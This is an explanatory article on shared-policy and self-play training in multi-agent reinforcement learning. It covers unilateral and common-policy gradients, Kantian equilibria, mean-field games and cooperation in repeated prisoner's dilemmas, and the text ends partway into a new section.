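# Shared-policy and symmetric-strategy training in multi-agent reinforcement learning

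## What does it mean for agents to share a policy?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in one environment, and each agent's reward depends on what the others do. The agents may be simulated robots, cars on a motorway, players of a video game or copies of one AI system. Each agent could have its own policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action for each observation. Many designers instead train a single policy and have every agent run it, mainly to save data and computation. This looks a good deal like the old moral test of asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way, though how far the likeness goes depends on the details of training.

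### Games, returns and gradients

The usual model of such an environment is the Markov game. *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) defines it by a number of players, a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function for each player, a transition rule and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each step, all players act at once. The transition rule gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and everyone's actions, and each player then receives a reward. In many applications, an agent sees only part of the state, called its observation.

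An agent learns to maximise its expected return, the discounted sum of its rewards:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

With γ = 0.99, a common choice, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now.

Games can be classified by how the players' rewards are related. In a common-payoff game, all players always receive the same payoff, as when a team of robots earns a single score. In a zero-sum game, such as chess, one side's gain is the other's loss. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, fishers who share a lake all want the fish stock to survive, but each also wants a bigger catch.

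Two families of learning method come up repeatedly in this field. Policy-gradient methods represent the policy as a neural network with weights θ, let it play, and then shift the weights so that actions which led to high returns become more probable. In its simplest form the update follows the average, over many episodes, of

$$g = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)\, G_t$$

where $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$ is the probability of the action the agent took given its observation, and $G_t$ is the discounted reward it collected from that step on. Q-learning methods take another route. They estimate a value Q for each action in each situation, meaning the return to expect after taking it, and the agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate.

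### How parameter sharing works

Parameter sharing means training one network on the experience of several agents, all of which act by it. The training loop runs as follows:

1. Every agent takes a copy of the current network and acts on its own observations.
2. The training program records what each agent observed, did and earned, and pools the records.
3. From the pooled records the program computes a single update to the network's weights.
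4. Every agent receives the new version, and the loop starts again.

Policy-gradient methods pool the agents' experience by averaging. Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues (2020), in *Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games*, write the shared update for n agents as $(g_1 + \cdots + g_n)/n$, where $g_i$ is the expression above computed from agent i's observations, actions and rewards. The program treats the n records as separate stretches of one policy's experience. Q-learning versions pool earlier. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system in which all agents write their experience into one memory and the program updates one network using random batches from it, so a single batch mixes the experience of many agents.

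This procedure does not require a common reward. Each record contains the rewards of the agent that produced it, so a designer can run the same loop on a team task, a contest or a mixed-motive game, although the agents can learn very different behavior in each. Vadori and colleagues, for example, trained a market of merchants who each earned their own income.

Once training ends, the agents no longer need the central program. Each runs its own copy of the network and acts on its own observations. Researchers call this arrangement centralised training with decentralised execution.

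### From two hunters to hundreds of agents

Policy sharing is older than deep learning. Tan (1993), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied simulated hunters that learned by Q-learning to chase randomly moving prey on a grid. In one experiment, two hunters used and updated the same policy. One hunter kept the table of values, while the other sent in what it sensed, received an action in return and reported the reward. The shared table received twice as many updates per step, so the pair learned much faster than two independent hunters, but their final performance was no better. Either hunter could catch the prey alone, so the experiment showed that sharing reduced the experience needed but provided little evidence about cooperation.

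Deep learning brought the method back. In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) trained agents that had to invent a way to signal to one another to earn a joint reward. In one version they trained a single network for all the agents, which left fewer weights to learn and so sped up learning.

Gupta, Egorov and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared parameter sharing with two alternatives. The first was a central controller that reads every agent's observation and chooses every agent's action. This scales poorly, since eight agents with five actions each have 390,625 joint actions. Gupta and colleagues could reduce this to 40 outputs by choosing each agent's action separately, but the space of joint observations still grew exponentially with the number of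 agents. The second alternative, concurrent learning, gives each agent its own network. This makes specialised roles easier to learn, but agents cannot learn from one another's experience, and each agent's environment keeps changing as the others learn.

Gupta and colleagues compared parameter sharing, concurrent learning and a central controller on a pursuit game, in which eight pursuers on a 16-by-16 grid had to surround evaders on four sides. Parameter sharing and concurrent learning both beat the central controller. They judged sharing the most scalable of the three and used it for the rest of their work, which included tasks with hundreds of agents in the environment. All their tasks were cooperative, so the comparison doesn't show how the methods perform when agents have conflicting interests.

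Researchers still use parameter sharing because it is efficient. *Meta-Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast Adaptation of Interactive Policies* (2026), on autonomous driving, gives all vehicles one network because their dynamics are identical and sharing makes training more efficient. It acknowledges that one network might restrict what the vehicles can learn, though no such loss appeared in its simulations. Kim, Oh and Kim (2026), in *Prism*, call parameter sharing a key strategy for training at scale but warn that fully shared networks often collapse into uniform behaviour.

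### Self-play

Self-play means training a policy in games whose other seats are filled by copies of the same policy. The name is most familiar from board games, where a program improves by playing itself, while "parameter sharing" comes from work on teams. The two overlap almost entirely. Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020), in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that full parameter sharing in a purely competitive game is the same method as naive self-play, even if people seldom describe it that way. ("Naive" separates it from variants that keep older versions of the policy as opponents.)

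Vadori and colleagues extend the point to games with any mixture of interests. They show that the shared update is equivalent, on average, to self-play, in which every agent uses the current policy and each step improves the return of one randomly chosen agent while the others stay fixed. Using every agent's record instead of one agent's makes the estimate less noisy without changing its average direction. Parameter sharing and self-play therefore differ little in practice, although the first term refers to the source of the weights and data and the second to the policies that the learner trains with.

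### One policy, different behaviour

Agents that share a policy can still act differently. A policy maps observations to actions, and two agents in different places observe different things. Two taxis that follow the rule "drive to the nearest waiting passenger" will usually head for different corners. If the policy has memory, agents with different histories also have different internal states, as Foerster and colleagues note. If the policy randomises, two agents can act differently even when they observe the same thing. A designer can also add each agent's identity to its observation (agent indication), so that the shared network can learn different behaviour for each agent.

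Vadori and colleagues use chess as an example. Suppose two people each submit a chess program, and a coin toss decides who has White. Each program has to know how to play both colours. White and Black make different moves throughout the game, but the same program could play both sides.

### Symmetric games and equilibrium

A game is symmetric if swapping the players' strategies swaps their payoffs in the same way. With two players, the first player's payoff from playing a against b must equal the second player's payoff from playing b against a. A single chess game with fixed colours is not symmetric, because White moves first, but the contest between two programs is symmetric if it includes the coin toss for colours. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, apply the same reasoning to taxis of different types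 in an uneven town. If each taxi is equally likely to be of any type and to start anywhere, choosing the policies beforehand is a symmetric game. They expect such symmetry to be common where AI systems run the same code or the same learned weights.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The players might still all do better by changing together, so an equilibrium can be bad for everyone. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version below, the row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

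| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defection earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Since it earns more either way, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would rather have 3 than 1.

In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can settle for a hare. A hunter who goes after the stag alone catches nothing.

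| Stag hunt | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | −10, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, −10 | 1, 1 |

If the other hunter goes for the stag, joining in earns 4 and hunting hare earns 3, so both hunting stag is a Nash equilibrium. If the other hunts hare, hunting stag earns −10 and hunting hare earns 1, so both hunting hare is also an equilibrium. Both players do better if they both hunt stag, and neither is tempted to exploit the other, but each risks hunting stag alone.

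### The universalization test

Universalization means judging an action or policy by what would happen if everyone adopted it. The economist John Roemer turned the idea into a solution concept for games, and Roemer (2017), in *A theory of cooperation with an application to market socialism*, gives the formal version. In a symmetric game, a simple Kantian equilibrium is the common action or policy that each player would most like all players to use. If $r(a, \ldots, a)$ is what each player receives when all of them play a, it is the action a* for which

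$$r(a^*, \ldots, a^*) \ge r(a, \ldots, a) \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

In a Markov game, the same comparison applies to whole policies. Bharadwaj and colleagues call a deterministic policy a simple Kantian equilibrium if, from every starting state, no player would prefer that everyone follow some other deterministic policy.

A Nash player chooses the best strategy given what the others are doing. A Kantian player, as described in *How we cooperate* (Roemer, 2018), asks, "What is the single strategy I would most like all of us to play?" In the prisoner's dilemma above, the answer is to cooperate, since everyone then gets 3 instead of 1. In the stag hunt, it is to hunt stag, since everyone then gets 4 instead of 1. Everyone hunting stag is also a Nash equilibrium, but everyone cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma is not.

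Whether these answers still hold when players may randomise depends on the payoffs. When both players of the prisoner's dilemma cooperate with probability p, each expects $1 + 3p - p^2$, which is highest at p = 1. If the reward for lone defection rises from 5 to 7, each expects $1 + 5p - 3p^2$, which peaks at about 3.08 when p = 5/6, slightly above the 3 from full cooperation. A lone defection now brings the pair 7 in total, against 6 for mutual cooperation, so each player does better if both defect occasionally. The test therefore doesn't always recommend full cooperation. Roemer derives the general case.

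Roemer's player compares outcomes in which everyone acts alike, but it weighs only its own payoff, so it is not altruistic. *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2021) notes that the connection to Kant's own philosophy is loose and that Roemer recognises this.

Roemer thinks the Kantian question makes sense only if people have grounds to trust that others will ask it too, and he regards Nash equilibrium as the rational solution of a game that people truly play only once. People need time and experience to build such trust. Agents that run one network appear to meet the condition from the start, because they all have the same policy. Bharadwaj and colleagues similarly observe that "everyone reasons as I do" can be literally true for agents that share source code.

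Still, two agents that always defect also share a policy. Sharing ensures that all agents use the same rule, but training may not find the rule that gives them the highest return when they all use it. Whether it does depends on whether each update uses the unilateral gradient, which measures how an agent's return changes when only its own policy changes, or the common-policy gradient, which measures how it changes when every agent's policy changes together.

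## Does training a shared policy find what is best if everyone follows it?

In a mixed-motive game, standard parameter sharing usually does not find the policy that is best if everyone follows it. Every agent will run the updated policy, but the training algorithm computes each update as if only one agent would change. Training can therefore settle on a policy that no agent would gain by abandoning alone, even though all of them would gain by abandoning it together. It gets closer to the best common policy if the agents learn from a team reward, or if the algorithm tests each change on all of them at once.

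### Two ways to measure a change

Let u(x, y) be the expected return of an agent that uses policy x while all the others use policy y. When every agent runs the network with weights θ, each agent's expected return is u(θ, θ). A small change in θ affects this return by changing both the agent's own behavior and the behavior of the others.

The unilateral gradient counts only the agent's own change. With ∂₁u for the derivative with respect to the agent's own policy and ∂₂u for the derivative with respect to everyone else's, it is

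$$\partial_1 u(\theta, \theta).$$

The common-policy gradient counts both:

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\, u(\theta, \theta) = \partial_1 u(\theta, \theta) + \partial_2 u(\theta, \theta).$$

The extra term is the effect of the others' change on the agent. For fishers who share a lake, it is each fisher's loss when everyone else fishes harder. If this term opposes the agent's own gain and outweighs it, the two gradients point in opposite directions.

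The common-policy gradient climbs u(θ, θ), the quantity that the universalization test compares. It isn't guaranteed to reach a simple Kantian equilibrium because, like any method that climbs in small steps, it can stop at a local peak when a quite different policy would be better for everyone.

### What pooled experience measures

The pooled update from the previous section multiplies the gradient of each agent's log-probabilities by that agent's own rewards. But agent i's rewards also depend on what agent j did, and agent j chose its actions with the same weights. To capture the full effect of θ on the average return, the program would have to pair every agent's actions with every agent's rewards:

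$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\sum_t \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_t^{j} \mid o_t^{j})\, G_t^{i}.$$

Pooling keeps only the terms in which i and j are the same agent, so it leaves out the effect of one agent's behaviour on another agent's return.

Proposition 1 of Vadori and colleagues gives the result formally. They define $\hat V(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ as the expected return of a randomly chosen agent that uses $\pi_1$ while all the others use $\pi_2$, so $\hat V$ plays the part of u. (If the agents differ in type, it averages over the types.) With unlimited data, the pooled update equals

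$$\nabla_{\theta_1} \hat V(\pi_\theta, \pi_\theta),$$

where the derivative applies only to the first policy. This is the unilateral gradient at the point where all agents use the same policy. The proof treats each agent's term separately: $g_i$ is already known to measure how agent i's return responds to its own policy while the others stay put, and an average of such terms has the same property.

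### Where self-play comes to rest

If training follows the unilateral gradient, it can settle only where no agent sees a gain in changing alone. Vadori and colleagues call such a policy a shared equilibrium. Formally, π* is a shared equilibrium if

$$\hat V(\pi^*, \pi^*) \ge \hat V(\pi, \pi^*) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi.$$

A shared equilibrium is a symmetric Nash equilibrium of a game in which each player submits a whole policy, as in a contest between two chess programs. In an ε-shared equilibrium, no agent can gain more than ε by being the only one to switch policies.

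Self-play does not always reach a shared equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose training starts with a policy that always plays rock. Paper beats rock, so the policy moves to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. Each new policy beats the last, and the cycle never ends, even though playing each move a third of the time is a shared equilibrium.

Vadori and colleagues rule out such loops with a condition that they call extended transitivity. It requires a bounded function T, which assigns a number to each policy, such that

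$$\text{for every } \varepsilon > 0 \text{ there is a } \delta > 0 \text{ with: } u(y, x) - u(x, x) > \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; T(y) - T(x) > \delta.$$

Whenever an agent gains noticeably by playing y in a population that plays x, y must also score noticeably higher than x on T. They interpret T as the skill players acquire in the game. Rock-paper-scissors has no such function, since T would have to rise from rock to paper, from paper to scissors and from scissors back to rock.

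Under this condition, self-play reaches an ε-shared equilibrium in a finite number of steps, provided that each step gains more than ε against the current policy. This is because every step raises T by more than δ, and T is bounded. For example, if T lies between 0 and 1 and δ is 0.01, there can be at most 100 steps. If the numbers of states, actions and types are finite and rewards are bounded, an exact shared equilibrium also exists.

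The theorem is weaker in practice than it sounds because it assumes that training will find an improvement of size ε whenever one exists. A gradient method searches only nearby policies and can miss a better one farther away. *Towards Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning driven Over-The-Counter Market Simulations* (Vadori, Ardon and colleagues, 2022), a later paper by some of the same researchers, adds convergence rates under a similar assumption, closely related to generalized ordinal potential games. In those games, a single function rises whenever any player gains by changing its own strategy. The researchers also point out that no known algorithm guaranteed convergence to a Nash equilibrium in general games with many players and continuous states and actions, so some restriction of this kind was hard to avoid.

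### The prisoner's dilemma

The two gradients give opposite answers in the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section. Suppose one player cooperates with probability p and the other with probability q. The first player's expected payoff is

$$u(p, q) = 3pq + 0 \cdot p(1-q) + 5(1-p)q + (1-p)(1-q) = 1 - p + 4q - pq.$$

Its derivative with respect to p is −1 − q, which is negative for every q. The unilateral gradient therefore always lowers the probability of cooperation, so a shared policy trained on individual rewards learns to defect, and each player gets a payoff of 1.

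If both players use the same probability p, each expects 1 + 3p − p², as before. The derivative is 3 − 2p, which is at least 1 for every p between 0 and 1, so the common-policy gradient always raises cooperation and both players end up with 3. The unilateral gradient gives a different result because it omits the derivative of u with respect to q. That derivative is 4 − p, so each player gains far more from the other's cooperation than it loses by its own.

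Suppose the shared policy cooperates with probability 0.5, which gives each player 2.25. If one player lowered its probability to 0.4 while the other stayed at 0.5, the first would get 2.40, so the unilateral gradient points towards less cooperation. But both players run the new policy, so each gets 2.04. Later updates lower the probability further for the same reason. Returns therefore fall throughout training, even though each update would raise a player's return if only that player changed.

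A neural network would usually produce p by applying a sigmoid function to its output, which multiplies both gradients by p(1 − p). This slows learning when p is near 0 or 1 but doesn't change its direction.

The prisoner's dilemma also meets the extended-transitivity condition. A player who moves from x to y in a population that plays x gains (x − y)(1 + x). If that gain exceeds ε, y is below x by more than ε/2, so T(p) = −p works with δ = ε/2. The skill that self-play acquires here is defection. Extended transitivity ensures that training settles somewhere, but not that the outcome is good for the players.

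If lone defection earns 7 instead of 5, the common-policy gradient is 5 − 6p, so training settles at p = 5/6, the Kantian answer given earlier. The unilateral gradient becomes −1 − 3q, which still leads to defection.

### Adding up the rewards

A designer can obtain the common-policy gradient from the ordinary pooled update by changing the rewards. In a symmetric two-player game, the players receive u(x, y) and u(y, x). Suppose the program gives each of them the sum:

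$$S(x, y) = u(x, y) + u(y, x).$$

Now take the unilateral gradient of S, changing x alone. In the first term x is the player's own policy, and in the second it is the other player's policy, so

$$\partial_1 S(x, y) = \partial_1 u(x, y) + \partial_2 u(y, x).$$

At x = y = θ this becomes

$$\partial_1 S(\theta, \theta) = \partial_1 u(\theta, \theta) + \partial_2 u(\theta, \theta) = \frac{d}{d\theta}\, u(\theta, \theta),$$

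which is the common-policy gradient on the original reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, S = 2 + 3p + 3q − 2pq. Its derivative with respect to p is 3 − 2q, which equals 3 − 2p when both players use the same policy.

So at a shared policy, an agent that cares only about its own reward but assumes that everyone will change with it updates in the same direction as an agent that cares about the total reward but assumes that it will change alone.

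The result extends to any number of agents. Let $U_i$ be agent i's return and let ∂ⱼ be the derivative with respect to agent j's policy. If every agent receives the sum of all the returns, the pooled update is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j \partial_j \Big(\sum_i U_i\Big) = \frac{d}{d\theta}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i U_i(\theta, \ldots, \theta)\right),$$

the common-policy gradient of the average return. This step doesn't need the game to be symmetric. If the agents receive the average instead of the sum, the update is n times smaller and points the same way.

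In a common-payoff game, all agents have the same return U. The common-policy gradient is the sum of the derivatives ∂ⱼU and the pooled update is their average, so both point in the same direction. Multiplying the pooled update's learning rate by n, the number of agents, makes the two identical.

### Which training choices give which gradient

Some methods train by black-box search instead of using the policy gradient. The program randomly changes the weights, runs some episodes, records the score, and moves the weights towards the changes that scored well. The outcome depends on which agents receive the changed weights. If all of them do, the score measures what happens when everyone changes, and the search approximately follows the common-policy gradient even though each agent keeps its own reward.

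In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose the current policy cooperates half the time and the candidate cooperates 60% of the time. If both players try the candidate, each gets 2.44 instead of 2.25, so the search accepts it. If only one player tries it, that player gets 2.10 and the search rejects it.

| Training choice | Gradient it follows | Result in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled updates, each agent learns from its own reward | Unilateral | Both defect |
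| Pooled updates, all agents learn from the summed or average reward | Common-policy, up to a constant factor | Both cooperate |
| Black-box search, all agents try the new weights | Common-policy, approximately | Both cooperate |
| Black-box search, one agent tries the new weights | Unilateral, approximately | Both defect |

The methods for estimating the common-policy gradient have drawbacks. A team reward credits each action with every agent's returns, including those the action did not affect, which adds noise that tends to grow with the number of agents. Black-box search uses one score for a whole set of episodes, which gives little information about which actions mattered. Kant-Q, from Bharadwaj and colleagues, instead builds the Kantian comparison into Q-learning.

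Not every designer wants the common-policy gradient. Vadori, Ardon and colleagues simulate a currency market in which dealers share a policy and compete for customers. Each dealer learns from its own mix of profit and market share. Training them on their combined profits would teach them to act as a cartel, so a shared equilibrium is the right target for modeling a competitive market.

### Very large populations

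The same distinction has a well-developed theory for populations so large that no single agent matters. In a mean-field game, each agent is affected only by the distribution of the others, such as the number of cars on each road. Makkar, Unger and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations*, write J(π; η) for the return of one agent that uses π while the population uses η. A policy η is a Nash equilibrium if the gap

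$$\max_\pi J(\pi; \eta) - J(\eta; \eta)$$

is zero. Mean-field control instead looks for the policy that maximises J(η; η), the return when everybody uses it. Economists would call the result a social optimum. J is u under another name, and the two problems correspond to the unilateral and the common-policy view.

The policy that is best if everyone follows it can differ from a Nash equilibrium even in a huge population, where one agent has a negligible effect on the rest. Traffic can change a great deal when all drivers adopt a new rule, even though a single driver who changes route has almost no effect. A planner can lower the average travel time by sending some drivers along slower roads, while in a Nash equilibrium each driver takes the fastest road available and ignores the delay this causes to others.

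Angiuli, Fouque and Laurière (2021), in *Unified Reinforcement Q-Learning for Mean Field Game and Control Problems*, proposed a Q-learning algorithm meant to solve either problem. It minimises costs instead of maximising rewards, and it keeps two running estimates: a table Q with the expected cost of each action in each state, and a distribution μ that describes where the population is. Each step goes as follows:

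1. The program moves μ towards the agent's current state, by a fraction ρ^μ.
2. The agent usually takes the action with the lowest estimated cost, and occasionally a random one.
3. The environment returns a cost, which depends on μ, and a new state.
4. The program moves the Q value of that state and action towards the cost it has just observed plus the discounted estimate for the new state, by a fraction ρ^Q.

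The algorithm follows only one agent. Since every agent uses the same policy, the share of time this agent spends in each state should eventually match the share of the population in that state.

The ratio of the two learning rates is supposed to decide which problem the algorithm solves. If μ changes much more slowly than Q, the agent can find its best response to a nearly fixed population. The population then moves gradually towards that response, and the process ends at a Nash equilibrium. If μ changes much faster than Q, the population adjusts to each new policy before Q changes again. The costs the agent observes then reflect what happens when everyone follows the policy, which should lead to the social optimum.

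The gradual updates are also meant to help the method converge. A simpler method would repeatedly compute the best response to the current crowd and replace the crowd with the one that this response produces. Angiuli, Fouque and Laurière (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games, with Applications to Economics*, note that this fails to converge in many games, so they move both estimates only part of the way at each step. They apply their method to problems with a fixed end date, including one about traders who have to sell off their holdings.

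### A numerical example

To test the infinite-horizon algorithm, Angiuli and colleagues used a problem with a known solution. Agents move along a line, subject to random disturbances. An agent at position x that moves at speed α, in a population with mean position m, pays a running cost of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2 + 0.25\,(x - 1.5m)^2 + 0.5\,(x - 0.6)^2 + 5m^2.$$

Each agent is penalized for moving fast, for being far from 1.5 times the population mean, and for being far from a target at 0.6. All agents are also penalized heavily when the population mean is away from zero. This last penalty is the important one because no single agent can shift the mean.

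An agent that takes m as given ignores the last term and does best by staying near 0.4 + 0.5m. If every agent does this, m must equal 0.8, which is the Nash equilibrium. A planner accounts for the last term, and the optimal mean is about 0.05. Once the population has settled, the part of the running cost that depends on its mean position is about 3.26 at the Nash equilibrium, roughly 20 times the 0.16 at the social optimum.

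Angiuli and colleagues ran 80,000 episodes for each problem. They set ρ^μ to 1/(1 + k)^ω in episode k, so a larger exponent ω makes the rate shrink faster, and used a similar formula for ρ^Q based on how often the agent had tried each action in each state. The algorithm approximated the Nash equilibrium with exponents of 0.55 for Q and 0.85 for μ, and the social optimum with 0.65 and 0.15. By the last episode, a new observation of the agent's state had a weight of about 0.007% in the slow estimate of the crowd and about 18% in the fast one.

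The evidence for the social optimum is less clear. In the Nash case, the error in the population's mean shrank with more episodes. In the control case, it kept oscillating because the estimate gave so much weight to recent observations. Angiuli and colleagues averaged over the last 10,000 episodes to reduce this noise. A learning-rate exponent of 0.15 also violates the usual convergence conditions, which require the squared learning rates to have a finite sum.

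### Why speed is not enough

The explanation in terms of speed has a more basic problem. In self-play, all the copies adopt each update immediately, so they react as fast as possible, yet the shared policy still learns to defect in the prisoner's dilemma. The result depends on whether the program holds the others fixed when it values an action, not on how soon they catch up afterwards.

The two-rate scheme also comes to rest only at a Nash equilibrium if it keeps a single estimate of the crowd, whatever its learning rates. At a resting point, neither Q nor μ changes on average, so Q describes the best response to μ, and μ is the crowd that this response produces, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. To find the social optimum, the program has to value each action against the crowd that would result if everyone took that action in that state.

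Angiuli and colleagues defined a modified Q function of this kind in their 2021 analysis, but the algorithm they ran used one estimate of the crowd for all actions. That estimate put 18% of its weight on the newest observation, so the agent's own position shifted the crowd estimate used to compute its costs. This may help explain why the run came near the social optimum.

Angiuli, Fouque and colleagues (2024) made the requirement explicit in their convergence proof, *Convergence of Multiscale Reinforcement Q-Learning Algorithms for Mean Field Game and Control*, which splits the method into two algorithms. The one for mean-field games keeps a single distribution, while the one for mean-field control keeps a separate distribution and simulated agent for every combination of state and action. On the earlier example's grid of 41 positions and 21 speeds, that would mean 861 distributions instead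 of one.

The convergence proofs cover finite sets of states and actions. They start with an idealised version of the algorithm that updates every entry from exact averages, and end with one that learns only from the states and actions it visits. The accuracy of the answer depends on how much the algorithm smooths the agent's choice between actions. The learning rates still have to differ in the way the original paper proposed, but changing their ratio is no longer enough to turn one algorithm into the other.

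## Do selfish agents cooperate when one network learns for all of them?

Selfish agents that share a network can learn to cooperate if they play repeatedly and see one another's past actions, but they often fail to. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, training the shared network on each agent's individual reward leads to defection. In a repeated game, an agent that defects may lose its partner's later cooperation, so cooperating can be in its interest. Two Q-learners that share a table can learn to cooperate if training starts from suitable values. Language models that learn from their own rewards by playing copies of themselves have mostly become greedy.

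### The reciprocity threshold

Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma from the first section with no fixed end. Both follow a rule called grim trigger: cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever. If both keep cooperating, each earns 3 per round, for a return of 3/(1 − γ). A player who defects earns 5 once and at most 1 per round after that. Cooperation is at least as good if

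$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma} \ge 5 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}, \quad \text{which means} \quad \gamma \ge 0.5.$$

In general, the threshold discount factor is (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the payoff from lone defection, R from mutual cooperation and P from mutual defection. A typical discount factor of 0.99 is far above 0.5.

Cooperation requires more patience when the punishment is milder. Under tit-for-tat, a player copies the other's last move. Someone who defects once against this strategy and then cooperates again gets 5 and then 0 instead of 3 both times, so cooperation needs a discount factor of at least 2/3.

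Cooperation in a repeated game is not evidence of universalization, because a player who holds the other's policy fixed and cares only about its own return will also cooperate with a grim-trigger partner. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium at every discount factor, so meeting the threshold for sustaining cooperation doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

### Two Q-learners with one table

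Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) prove in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that self-play can move from defection to cooperation. Their players remember only the previous round, so there are four possible situations with two actions each, and the policy comes from a table of eight values. Both players use this table, and the program updates it from the first player's experience. Each player takes the higher-valued action with probability 1 − ε and the other action with probability ε.

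Four rules matter for the proof. A rule is stable if it is the best choice according to the values it produces when both players follow it.

| Rule | After both cooperated | After both defected | After only one defected | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Defect | Defect | Defect | Yes |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Yes |
| Pavlov | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Yes, in some games |
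| Lose-shift | Defect | Cooperate | Defect | No |

Under Pavlov, a lone defection leads to one round of mutual defection, after which both players cooperate again. The defector gains T − R at once and loses R − P a round later, so Pavlov deters defection only if

$$\gamma > \frac{T - R}{R - P}.$$

With the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the right-hand side is 1. No discount factor below 1 can meet the condition, so the result doesn't cover this case. If lone defection earned 4 instead of 5, any discount factor above 0.5 would meet the condition.

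The proof starts with players who always defect and never explore. Learning then goes through three phases:

1. Both players keep defecting, and the value of defecting after mutual defection falls towards its true level, P/(1 − γ). The table starts with a higher value for cooperating in that situation, so both players eventually try it.
2. The players now follow lose-shift, which makes them alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The value of defecting after mutual cooperation falls until it is lower than the value of cooperating.
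3. Both players cooperate after mutual cooperation, and they continue to do so.

This works only if the initial values are optimistic by the right amount. With R = 3, P = 1 and γ = 0.9, the value of cooperating after mutual defection must start between 10 and about 19.5, and the value of cooperating after mutual cooperation must start between about 19.5 and 30. The second value must also start above the value of defecting after mutual defection. When Bertrand and colleagues broke any of these conditions in simulations, the players did not reach Pavlov.

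Without exploration, the players always make the same move because they start in the same situation and read the same table. Neither player ever defects alone, so T does not appear in any update. Learning thus compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection, much as the universalization test does, but only because the two copies happen to move together.

Exploration breaks this link because one player occasionally defects alone, and the table records the gain. A second theorem shows that the players still reach a cooperative rule with high probability if the exploration rate ε and the learning rate are small enough. "Cooperative" here includes lose-shift, under which the players cooperate only every other round. In simulations with 100 runs per setting, no run led to cooperation when ε was 0.2, because Pavlov is no longer stable at that exploration rate.

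Bertrand and colleagues also trained a small neural network. They first had it play a random opponent, which taught it to defect, and then had it play itself while its exploration rate fell from 50% to 1%. It learned the Pavlov strategy after about 6,000 iterations. The proofs depend on self-play, although the researchers cite simulations in which two separate learners also cooperated most of the time.

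### Nine hundred agents with one network

Self-play with many agents gave a less encouraging result in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Weng and Lee placed 900 agents on a 30-by-30 grid whose edges wrap around. At each step, every agent chose to cooperate or defect, played that action against all four neighbours, and received the average of the four payoffs as its reward. If both agents in a pair cooperated, each got 1, and if both defected, each got 0. If only one defected, the defector got 1 + D and the cooperator got −D, where the dilemma strength D ranged from 0.10 to 0.40.

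All agents shared one deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action. It had a single hidden layer of 96 units and took five bits as input, one for the last action of each of the four neighbours and one for the agent's own. Agents chose actions with probability proportional to $e^{Q/\tau}$, where a higher temperature τ makes the choice more random. The temperature fell steadily over 95,000 training steps. Learning then stopped, and the researchers measured cooperation over 5,000 further steps at a temperature of 0.1. They repeated each setting 30 times and summarised exploration by B, the average temperature during the first half of training.

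More exploration and stronger dilemmas both reduced cooperation. At D = 0.25, cooperation stayed fairly high until B reached about 0.2, then fell steadily. Weng and Lee defined the boundary of collapse as the largest D at which more than 55% of actions were cooperative, and this boundary moved to milder dilemmas as exploration increased. The decline also appeared with 1,600 and 2,500 agents, and with other network sizes, discount factors, memory sizes, loss functions and optimisers.

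The researchers then tried several changes:

- **Ten networks instead of one.** They split the agents at random into ten groups of 90, each with its own network. The boundary again fell at first but partly recovered under strong exploration. However, these agents cooperated so much less overall that Weng and Lee had to lower the criterion from 55% to 15%. A shared network with 50% cooperation counts as collapsed, while ten networks with 20% do not.
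- **Signals about training.** Adding the current temperature to each agent's input helped a little under weak exploration and did harm under strong exploration. Adding a measure of training progress helped a lot, but only in a narrow middle range. With both signals, cooperation held steady and even rose slightly as exploration increased.
- **Other networks of neighbours.** Cooperation on a random network and on a network of modules was almost the same as on the grid. On a small-world network, which has mostly local links and a few distant ones, it was low at every level of exploration.

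According to the abstract, random networks eliminate cooperation, but in the experiments only the small-world network did. Weng and Lee attribute this to long-range links, but the random network also has many. Unequal numbers of neighbours may be a better explanation, since the number varied among small-world agents around an average of four.

### Is the learned representation to blame?

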